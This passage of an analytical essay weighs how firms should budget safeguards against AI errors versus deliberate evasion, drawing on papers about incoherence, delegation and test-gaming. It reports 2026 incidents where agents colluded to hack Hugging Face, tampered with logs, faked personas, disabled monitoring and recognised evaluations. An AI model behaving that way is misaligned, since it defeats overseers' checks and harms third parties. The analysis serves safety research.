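Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM replies that their definition of incoherence can't support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent by that definition, but it would hardly ever fail, and he sees no reason to rule out that it would pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stays the same or increases with model size.

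One of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of an accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He considers the link with task length extremely robust, and trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. He thinks low bias would still be reassuring, because any bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across occasions. The published trends come from 2025 models, and the models behind the 2026 incidents are considerably more capable.

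Even if the trends hold, they are weak evidence of how likely evasion is. The coding and multiple-choice tasks have known answers, and a model gains nothing by deliberately getting them wrong. An evader would therefore try to answer correctly, and its mistakes would look much like any other model's. Suppose the firm thinks an honest model has a 95% chance of showing this pattern of errors and an evader has a 90% chance. Seeing the pattern then lowers the probability that the model is an evader from 10% to 9.5%, so the firm should move less than a tenth of a unit of its budget.

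Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true of a schemer that acts on every occasion, but one that sabotages one attempt in ten belongs in the last row of the table, with an incoherence of 90%. A commenter on RobertM's post makes the related point that a perfect player would score as highly incoherent in games where the best strategy is to randomise. An evader that faced random spot checks could have a similar reason to vary its behaviour.

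A consistent error doesn't imply evasion either. A model that always misremembers the same formula is making an honest error, yet its incoherence is zero. The extra flaws that CrowdStrike linked to mentions of Tibet were also systematic, and they counted as honest errors. Splitting errors into bias and variance helps the firm choose among error-catching safeguards, because repeated sampling works on variance but not on bias, but it doesn't separate honest errors from evasion.

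Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important, and they do not recommend concentrating on random mistakes. They divide bias into the part that arises when a model fails to pursue its training objective and the part that arises when that objective is not what its developers intended. They believe the second part was not a serious problem in their own tasks, but they worry that it will come to dominate where objectives are badly specified, since better training reduces everything else.

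### What went wrong in 2026

Two investigations published in August 2026 describe failures that were neither random nor planted by researchers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying why, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

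About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks impossible to solve in the permitted way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer was much easier to satisfy than the agents believed.

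The agents behaved very consistently. Of the 533 active on the shared message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. The agents influenced one another, so these are not 533 independent observations, but repeated sampling would still have found very little disagreement.

At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person, so this may not be the deliberate evasion it sounds like. The agents also discussed all this openly in their written reasoning and showed no interest in disguising it.

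Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mention.

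The second investigation was UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to vouch for it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it.

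UK AISI says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Summerfield and colleagues, who had worked at the same institute, complained that researchers designed their scenarios to produce bad behaviour. That complaint applies less here because the challenge was meant to test hacking skill. But the models had open internet access and had some of their usual safety filters switched off. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and it is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

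Ordinary review stopped the worst attempt when a human maintainer of the project read the code and rejected it. People who favour error-catching safeguards can cite this in support, but UK AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

Other reports suggest that these were not isolated events. On 4 August, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that a second testing organisation had found models trying to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the answer depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Redwood Research has since described OpenAI agents repeatedly disabling monitoring. An agent might do this because a monitor is in the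 way of its task or because it is trying to avoid being observed, and only the second reason would make it the kind of evader that most worries the firm.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* discusses OpenAI's figure for ordinary use. In about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI attributes this partly to overeagerness to complete the task.

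Counting failures is a poor way to divide the budget, because failures differ in how much harm they do. If an ordinary flaw turned up in one task in ten, flaws would be 40 times as common as these actions, which turn up in one task in 400. But the two would cause the same total harm if each action did 40 times as much damage as a flaw, and a leak of customers' records could easily do that much more damage than a broken button. One of the Hugging Face investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls that single incident a major warning shot.

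### Why score-seeking fits neither type

Most of these failures look like score-seeking, which means doing whatever raises the measured score, whether or not the developer wanted it. Redwood Research reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack rewards because doing so increases their score, and that recent models also try to raise the scores of agents working alongside them. This would help explain why so many agents joined the Hugging Face attack, including some that risked failing their own tasks to help the others cheat.

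Score-seeking differs from honest error because the faults it produces depend on what is checked. If a test suite decides the agent's score, a score-seeking agent may write code that passes the tests and does little else. The faults will be in whatever the tests don't cover, and the firm will underestimate them for the same reason it would underestimate an evader's.

Under a strict reading of the definition, an agent that fools a scorer is deliberately evading a check. But a score-seeker has a reason to evade a check only if the check affects its score. This may be why the Hugging Face agents tried to alter records they thought the scorer would read but didn't try to disguise their reasoning. A score-seeker also has no reason to save its faults for where they would do the most damage. An evader with its own agenda might have reasons to do that and to evade checks that don't affect its score.

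The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI counts a model as a reward-seeker whether it seeks a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second kind would behave well only as long as good scores served its purpose, so it is an evader that has not yet had a reason to act. The firm also cannot rely on reading the agent's reasoning, since a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

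Score-seeking appears to be common, and some kinds of training increase it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested exploited loopholes in its instructions, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, raised the rate substantially when researchers used it to improve reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar change in one model, which came during training to favour hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions.

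Score-seeking may also lead to more serious misalignment. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments, and found that learning to cheat there could result in severe misalignment of other kinds. If reward hacking were twice as likely in an evader as in other models, seeing it in the firm's agent would raise the probability that the agent is an evader from 10% to 18%, and the best evasion-resistant spending from 5.2 units to 6.3. But if nearly every model reward hacks, seeing it will change the probability much less.

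### How a third type changes the split

Adding score-seekers to the illustration can raise or lower the budget, depending on which type the firm had counted them under. Suppose the firm based its 10% on incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and now assigns 8 of those 10 percentage points to score-seekers and 2 to evaders. Suppose also that a score-seeker would cause a loss of 300 without safeguards, compared with 100 for honest errors and 1,000 for an evader. The best amount to spend on evasion-resistant measures then falls from 5.2 units to 3.8 if only those measures work against score-seeking, and to 2.1 if only error-catching measures do. People who want to spend mainly on honest errors can fairly say that the incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence for an evader than they first seem.

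A firm may instead have counted score-seekers as honest, perhaps because it never thought of them. Suppose it now assigns a 20% chance that its model is a score-seeker and lowers the chance that the model is honest by the same 20 points. The table shows how many of ten units are best spent on evasion-resistant safeguards, again with invented numbers.

| What works against score-seeking | 1% chance of an evader | 10% chance of an evader |
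|---|---|---|
| No score-seekers in the calculation | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Only error-catching measures | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Both kinds, each at half strength | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Only evasion-resistant measures | 4.8 | 6.4 |

A firm that already gives evasion a 10% chance should change its plan only a little, but a sceptic who gives it 1% may have to change a great deal. If only evasion-resistant measures stop a score-seeker, the sceptic should spend almost half the budget on them, even though they are no more worried about scheming than before.

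Which row applies probably depends on the work, as overlap does. Isolation and narrow permissions would limit the overreaching seen in 2026, but they do nothing about a program written just to pass its tests. For that, the firm needs error-catching measures that the agent can't tailor its work to, such as tests it never sees. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they kept one benchmark secret from their automated researchers. Random review also helps if the reviewers look for more than the tests measure.

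Part of the remedy is to set tasks carefully. Wijk and colleagues link the cheating at OpenAI to impossible tasks, and UK AISI found that in a number of its runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. A firm can check that its tasks are solvable, and can score an honest report of failure better than a failed attempt to cheat. This would not be enough alone, since some of UK AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

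The sceptical firm might also do well to study its safeguards before studying its agent. If it thinks the second and fourth rows of the table are equally likely, learning which one is right would be worth about 4.6 in the illustration. The test that flags 80% of evaders was worth 3.6 at the same 1% chance of an evader.

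## The case for limiting what a model of unknown alignment can affect

A firm that can't tell whether its agent is an evader, and doubts that its safeguards would stop one, can still decide how much depends on the agent. If the agent never works on the login page, it can't put a security hole there, by mistake or on purpose. Narrow permissions already limit what the agent can affect, but the firm can go further and keep whole kinds of work away from it. The firm then loses the benefit of having the agent do that work.

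### An adviser that may be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how far to rely on an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. In their medical setting, a designer knows from past data what share of patients a risky treatment would help, but not which patients. The designer can show the AI a further attribute of the patients, such as the timing of their symptoms, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and not treating a patient scores 0.

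Suppose that 40 of 100 patients need the treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and scores 0, because treating everyone would do more harm than good. Now suppose an attribute divides the patients into a group of 40, all of whom need treatment, and a group of 60, none of whom do. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer treats the group of 40 and scores 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI instead reports that nobody in the group of 40 needs treatment and that two-thirds of the group of 60 do. The designer then treats the group of 60 and scores −0.6 per patient.

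The false report passes every check the designer can make. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the total agrees with the past data, and the group sizes are correct. To expose the lie, the designer would need to know how treatment turned out in each group, which is what the AI was supposed to report. The firm would have the same problem if it knew roughly how many of its programs had serious flaws and asked the agent which ones, because the agent could name the right number of programs, none of them seriously flawed.

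### Giving the AI influence over small groups

The designer can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that picks out fewer patients, such as one that separates just under 20 from the rest. A hostile AI can no longer get the larger group of more than 80 treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them, more than 40, need treatment, and the designer knows that only 40 patients do. It can still mislead the designer about the small group, for a score of about −0.2. An aligned AI can use the same attribute to find about 20 of the 40 patients who need treatment, for a score of about 0.2.

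Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. The trust point is full reliance on the AI, with a worst case of −0.6 and a best case of 0.4, and the distrust point is ignoring the AI, which scores 0 in both cases. These three points are the corners of what they call the efficient frontier, the set of policies whose best case can't be improved without making the worst case worse. Between distrust and hedge, raising the best case by one point lowers the worst case by one point. Between hedge and trust, it lowers the worst case by two points, because the hostile AI can again choose which group the designer treats.

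The hedge point exists only when between a third and two-thirds of patients need the treatment. Outside that range, the exchange is one for one all the way from distrust to trust. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10%, the attribute should single out no more than 10% of patients, in one group or in several rarer ones. The designer doesn't know how the attribute relates to need, so they can't make sure the AI uses it well and can only control how many people the AI can affect.

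To copy this policy, a software firm would have to limit its agent to parts of the program that account for a tenth of the possible loss, rather than to a tenth of the program. The model counts every wrongly treated patient equally, but a single fault in a critical part of a program might cause most of the possible damage. The firm would therefore need to know where losses could occur.

### How the choice moves with belief

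Let h be the chance that the AI is hostile. In the example where 40% of patients need treatment, full reliance has an expected score of 0.4(1 − h) − 0.6h, or 0.4 − h, and the hedge has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.4h. The designer should therefore rely fully on the AI if h is below one-third, hedge if h is between one-third and one-half, and ignore the AI if h is above one-half.

The value of learning the AI's type follows from these payoffs, though Fudenberg and Liang don't calculate it. At h = 10%, full reliance has an expected score of 0.30. A designer who knew the type would rely on an aligned AI and ignore a hostile one, for an expected score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so knowing the type is worth 0.06.

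| Chance the AI is hostile | Best policy | Expected score, type unknown | Expected score, type known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full reliance | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 40% | Hedge | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 60% | Ignore the AI | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

At 40%, the designer who can't find out whether the AI is misaligned gets almost nothing from it. Knowing would be worth 0.24 if the only choices were full reliance and none, so hedging recovers only a sixth of the value lost by not knowing.

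A quota does better. In an April 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Liang let the designer fix in advance the share of each group to treat, which reduces the frontier to a single line along which gains and losses are equal. In the example, with a quota of 40 patients, a hostile AI could push the score no lower than −0.4, because it could no longer get 60 people treated. At h = 40%, the expected score rises to 0.08 and the value of knowing the AI's type falls to 0.16.

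When relying more on an AI would gain as many points if it is aligned as it would lose if it is hostile, a designer who cares only about the expected score should rely on it fully if it is more likely aligned than hostile, and otherwise not at all. Partial reliance then suits designers who want to limit the worst case, perhaps because they couldn't survive it.

In the 2025 paper, the designer can also make partial reliance worthwhile by choosing attributes according to how much they could possibly reveal. At intermediate beliefs, the best attributes can show that a patient certainly needs treatment but can never show that a patient certainly doesn't. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is as likely to be hostile as aligned, so that full reliance has an expected score of zero. Under the paper's formulas, the best attribute singles out about 16% of patients, and at least 16% of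 every group it defines must need treatment. An aligned AI then scores 0.16. A hostile one scores −0.11, because some of the patients it selects for treatment still need it, and the average is a small gain of 0.03. Fudenberg and Liang keep this asymmetry in their June 2026 revision. The firm's equivalent would be to prefer jobs in which even the agent's worst work has some use.

### Trusting a system with one kind of problem

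Hostility is an extreme assumption, and people often delegate to advisers whose aims differ only somewhat from their own. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann and colleagues argue that whether to delegate should depend on the agent's alignment, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

One of the paper's examples involves a tradeoff between accuracy and alignment. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it, for an average of 2. Bob can peek into another box to rule out one of the three values. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would get her an average of 2.33. But he values whatever is in the box either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when he shouldn't or leaves it closed when he should open it. A recalculation using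 plain averages of the cases the paper lists gives her 1.92 with Bob, slightly less than she gets without him. Finding out which bias he has wouldn't give her a reason to prefer him, because he gets her exactly 2 if he values the contents 4 higher and 1.83 if he values them 3 lower.

In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and differ only in reach. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. Her average is 0.67 and his is 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he kept some of the difference. But greater reach can also give an agent access to much worse options. Reach is the only one of the three factors that a firm can set directly.

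Being willing to delegate every problem is far more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues prove that someone willing to do this must come to agree with the agent's preferences on learning what it believes and wants. Otherwise, the two would still disagree about some pair of options, and the person should not delegate a choice between just those two.

Disagreement can be harmless when there is only one kind of problem. Suppose you think rain is as likely as not, and an adviser says 60% on days when it will certainly rain and 40% on days when it certainly won't. You should let this adviser decide whether to buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains, whatever the price. If a ticket costs 90 cents on a rainy day, the adviser will refuse it, although you would buy it if you knew what 60% meant. But you would have refused it on your own too, so you lose nothing by delegating.

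There is a case for deciding separately, for each kind of work, whether to let an AI agent do it. A firm might reasonably let its agent write tests and fix page layouts, even if it would never let the agent decide who can read customers' records. The firm needs much less evidence of good behaviour to let the agent write tests and fix layouts than to let it do everything.

### One limit for every type

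*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows when a firm gains nothing by testing an agent first in order to set different limits for different types of agent. The paper studies a cap on what an agent may do when the direction of the agent's bias is known, such as a tendency to spend too much.

Suppose an agent pays refunds, and the right refund is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent knows the right amount. It is equally likely to be unbiased, and try to pay exactly that amount, or biased, and try to pay $50 more. If the loss is the square of the error, the average loss without a cap on refunds is 1,250. The best single cap for an agent of unknown type is about $65, which reduces the average loss to 539. A firm that knew the agent's type would cap the biased agent at $50 and leave the unbiased one uncapped, for an average loss of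 417. The single cap therefore achieves about 85% of the reduction possible with full knowledge of the type.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that if an agent of any type can pass for any other type, and no bias is too large, a single cap does at least as well as any set of permissions that depends on what the agent reveals about itself, because a biased agent would present itself as unbiased to get the looser cap. When agents can hide a capability but can't fake one, the value of evaluating them first depends on how capability relates to bias. If more capable agents are more biased, evaluation still adds nothing, because they can underperform to get a looser cap. If more capable agents are less biased, evaluation does as well as knowing each agent's type, because the more biased agents can't pass the harder test.

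A diagnostic that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as interpretability, might avoid this problem. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose another in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, a kind of test that the AI can't tell from deployment. Bergemann and colleagues find that interpretability is worth more when the system is better aligned on average, because the designer gives such a system more freedom and so risks more by misjudging its bias.

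### What narrower use does to the safeguard budget

The firm example shows the same link between the agent's freedom and the value of diagnosis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm keeps its agent away from logins, payments and customers' records. The loss from honest errors without safeguards falls from 100 to 50, and the loss from an evader falls from 1,000 to 200, but the firm gives up work worth 20. The chance of an evader is 10%, the budget is ten units, and the two kinds of safeguard do not overlap.

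| | Broad use | Narrow use, whatever the firm learns | Use depends on what the firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, type unknown, including forgone work | 42.3 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Value of certainty about the type | 32.9 | 10.2 | 25.9 |
| Value of the test that flags 80% of evaders and 10% of others | 12.4 | 3.9 | 8.2 |

Narrow use reduces the loss from failures from 42.3 to 13.4, so it is worthwhile if the work given up is worth less than about 29. It also lowers the best amount to spend on evasion-resistant safeguards from 5.2 units to 3.6, because it removes a larger share of the harm an evader could do than of the harm from honest errors. It cuts the value of the test by more than two-thirds, so a firm that intends to keep its agent on minor work permanently should spend little on finding out whether it is misaligned.

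The last column is for a firm that would widen the agent's work after a clean result. For this firm, knowing for certain whether the agent is misaligned regains most of its value, because the firm can recover the forgone work if the agent turns out to make only honest errors. Narrow use substitutes for that knowledge only if a firm has given up on wider use. Other firms can use it to reduce their losses while they wait to learn more.

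The case also depends on the prior probability that the model is an evader. If that probability is 1%, narrow use saves only 9.6 but costs 20. The sceptical firm that spends mainly on honest errors should then let its agent work broadly, unless it can find restrictions that cost less.

### Partial alignment, repeated decisions and commercial pressure

Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that real systems may be partly aligned. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still behave in ways their users don't want. A score-seeker that neglects whatever its score leaves out is very different from an adviser that picks the most harmful lie available. For the score-seeker, a worst case of −0.6 is too pessimistic, so the calculation recommends too much restriction.

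The best case may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the attribute perfectly identifies who needs treatment. For cases where fewer than a third of patients need treatment, Fudenberg and Liang's appendix adds a separate chance that the attribute relates to need in the least favourable way. Their formula implies that the designer should use the AI only if this chance and the chance that the AI is hostile add up to less than one. For example, if the attribute has an 80% chance of being no help, the AI must be less than 20% likely to be hostile.

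Their designer also decides only once, while a firm can start its agent on minor work and widen its use as evidence comes in. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty (2026)* models repeated decisions of this kind, in which the system's authority should increase as the evidence improves but not as uncertainty grows. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning by trial and error whether to delegate, but warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A good record on page layouts is also weak evidence of what an evader would do with the payment system, since the evader might have had no reason to misbehave before it had that access.

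Commercial agents can be hard for a firm to restrict. *How Agents Ask for Permission (2026)*, which surveys 21 research papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents, finds that the commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, which is AI guardrails that users can't always control. A firm that wants a fixed limit may have to build it outside the agent.

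Competition also pushes firms towards broad use. A firm that restricts its agent is the only one to lose work as a result, while other firms share the benefit if a failure would have spread to them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each firm treats this common risk as something it can't affect. Firms may then install more AI capacity than is good for everyone, and a small coordinated cut can leave people better off. The result can reverse with two industries, because more AI in one can raise the prices of the other's products and draw the other's agents back to useful work. A firm deciding alone would still tend to leave out the harm its agent could do to others, so its calculation will understate how worthwhile narrow use is for everyone affected.

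## Whether tests still inform when the model may be playing to them

Anyone who tests a model's type before choosing safeguards relies on the diagnostic to flag most evaders. The illustration has so far used a fixed rate of 80%, as one might for a blood test, since blood doesn't change when a doctor examines it. But a model that takes account of the firm's checks can also take account of its diagnostics, and an evader has a reason to lower that rate.

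Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions until the test was over. That software was deliberate, but similar behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce fast, and checked how fast they reproduced during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce fast at all other times.

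### What a thousand clean tests prove

Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that has built a coding assistant and thinks it is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and will use the assistant 10,000 times if it doesn't deliberately write insecure code in any of them. The table gives the results for four kinds of misaligned assistant. Some of the figures come from the paper, and the rest follow from the paper's model.

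| Misaligned assistant | Chance it passes every test | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in a random 1% of tasks | 0.004% | Under 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't recognise tests, and chooses how often to misbehave | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises 1% of real tasks as certainly real | 100% | 50% | 100 |

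A clean test record is close to proof of alignment if misbehaviour is random. But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test will pass them all, as an aligned one would, so the company learns nothing about its alignment. The record still shows that the assistant can write secure code, as Kovařík and colleagues note, so the company can still learn something about unintentional errors from the tests.

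An assistant that can't recognise tests has to balance passing them against writing insecure programs afterwards. If it misbehaves at a rate r, it passes with probability (1 − r)^1000 and then writes 10,000r insecure programs. The expected number of insecure programs is the product of the two, which is largest when r is about one in 1,000. A clean record is then weak evidence, given the number of tests. But the company still benefits from testing, because an assistant that passes will write about 10 insecure programs instead of 10,000.

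This result depends on the assumption that writing secure code is worth the same to the assistant as never being used. If it disliked writing secure code as much as it liked writing insecure code, it would misbehave about half the time, and the tests would almost certainly catch it. If it gained even slightly from being used while it behaved, its best strategy would be never to misbehave.

Real assistants are likely to see occasional clues about whether they are being tested. Clues that appear only in tests do limited harm to testing. If real tasks never contain clues, the assistant's best opportunity to misbehave is a task without clues, and some of those are tests. Clues that appear only in real tasks are much worse, because the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one. Kovařík and colleagues point out that adding more tests then makes no difference. With 1,000 tests that contain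 no clues, their model implies that waiting for a clue is the assistant's best plan once more than about one real task in 1,000 contains one.

The firm may therefore gain more from making real work resemble its tests than from making the tests more realistic. Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting deployment inputs to match those in testing, which is easier if the firm gives its agent only a few kinds of work. Narrow use would then also make a clean test record more informative.

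The company in this example rejects the assistant after one deliberate fault, so it must be able to tell deliberate faults from accidental ones. It can't do this with an insecure login page, and if it rejected every assistant that wrote one, it would have none left. When Kovařík and colleagues extend their model to include harm that can't be detected, a misaligned assistant never has a reason to behave well.

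### What a gamed test costs the firm

The running illustration uses invented numbers and assumes a 10% chance that the agent is an evader. If an evader can make itself look exactly like other agents, the test flags 10% of evaders, the same share as of other agents, and the EVSI falls from 12.4 to 0. Never triggering a flag would hide evaders less well, because any flag would then show that the agent was honest. A firm that knew evaders behaved this way could still get an EVSI of 1.7 from the test.

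So far the firm has lost only the price of the test. But if it still trusts the 80% figure, its expected loss rises from 42.3 to 56.1, as it did for the firm that overrated its test, so the test is worth −13.8. Nine results in ten are clean, whatever the agent's type, and after a clean result the firm cuts its evasion-resistant spending from 5.2 units to 2.7. If the agent is an evader, the firm's expected loss is then 449, compared with 212 without the test.

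Even an informative test can do harm if a firm overestimates its sensitivity. A firm that assumes a sensitivity of 80% gains from testing only if the true sensitivity is above about 47%.

### Why information can hurt

The value is −13.8 because the firm acts on a test result that it should have ignored. This doesn't contradict the rule that information can't be worth less than nothing, which applies to a lone decision-maker who judges the information correctly. Such a person can always ignore a test result, so having it can't leave them worse off, apart from what it cost.

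Information can leave a firm worse off, even if the firm judges it correctly, when somebody else responds to it. Insurance is a standard example in economics. Suppose a small firm has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to an evader, which would ruin it, and an insurer will cover the loss for a premium of 100. Then a perfect test comes out, and both see the result before signing a contract. The insurer now charges 1,000 if the firm has an evader and nothing if it doesn't. If the firm can do nothing else about an evader, it again faces a 10% chance of ruin, and would have been better off if nobody could test. Promising to ignore the result wouldn't help, because the insurer would still use it.

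The agent may also respond to the test result. An evader might behave well as long as it has a good reputation to protect. It loses that reason to behave well once it learns that the firm has identified it, so a firm that needs a week to withdraw its agent might be safer if the agent didn't know the result.

### When testing is worth more than certainty

An AI's response to being tested can also work in the firm's favour. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, the economists Chen and colleagues study an AI that knows how the testing works but can't remember earlier tasks or tell whether the current one is real or a test. This assumption is more reasonable for an AI than for an employee, because a developer can run many copies of a model from the same starting point.

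In their model, the developer gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned AI gains R from a bad action, loses 1 from a good one, and gets nothing if the developer doesn't use it. Suppose G is 0.1, R is 9 and the chance of misalignment is 10%. Without tests, the developer wouldn't use the AI, because it would expect to lose 0.01 by doing so.

Now suppose the developer runs ten tests and uses the AI only if it takes the good action in all of them. A misaligned AI would never be used if it always misbehaved and would gain nothing from being used if it always behaved, so its best plan is to behave about 82% of the time. That gives it a 13% chance of passing. The developer's expected payoff rises to 0.089, almost the 0.090 it would get if it knew the AI's type. With 50 tests, a misaligned AI would pass them all only 0.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the way testing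 exposes misaligned AIs the screening effect.

They also find that testing can be worth more than perfect information, because it can discipline a misaligned AI as well as reveal its type. Suppose that G is 1, so a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. Without tests, a developer would use the AI and expect 0.8. If it knew the AI's type, it would use only an aligned AI and expect 0.9, so perfect information is worth 0.1. But suppose it runs many tests and promises to use any AI that behaves well in at least a set share of them, just under 90%. A misaligned AI will then behave well just often enough to pass, and equally often in real work, because it can't tell tests from real work. The developer's expected payoff approaches 0.98, so testing is worth almost 0.18.

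This only works if the developer keeps its promise. An AI that behaves in 80% of tests would still be worth using, so the developer will be tempted to use it anyway, and an AI that expects this has less reason to behave. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer who can't commit gets at most what it would get from knowing the AI's type. If the AI also remembers its earlier tasks, the tests are worth nothing to such a developer, because at some point the AI can be sure that the work is real.

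Screening still works if the AI sees imperfect clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue also appears regularly in tests. The developer must also be able to simulate the task and judge the result. It can simulate a coding task fairly easily, but it would struggle to recognise a deliberate fault in the code.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become common enough to make published results hard to interpret. Researchers usually measure it by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they miss any recognition the model doesn't write down.

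In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to scheme less. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, scheming fell thirtyfold, but situational awareness rose during the training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. According to the talk's summary, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed evaluation awareness in between 54% and 80% of cases.

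Pan, summarising Redwood Research's *Sonnet 4.5's eval gaming seriously undermines alignment evals*, notes that Sonnet 4.5 mentions much more often than Sonnet 4 did that it is being evaluated, and that this seems to make it appear better behaved. If so, a developer that compared the two models' scores would overestimate how much alignment had improved.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found written signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

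If an evader recognised the firm's test at Astra's rate of 50.6% and then behaved like an ordinary agent, the test's sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 45%. A firm that knew this would still gain 3.5 from the test, but one that still assumed 80% would do slightly worse than if it had not tested. An evader might recognise tests more or less often than Astra does, and Apollo's figure does not show that Astra is an evader.

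The chain of thought has also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra states that the model is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contains. In tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly when testers had told it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but accepts that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

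The trend has continued in later models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed Mythos's behaviour.

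### What recognition does to behaviour

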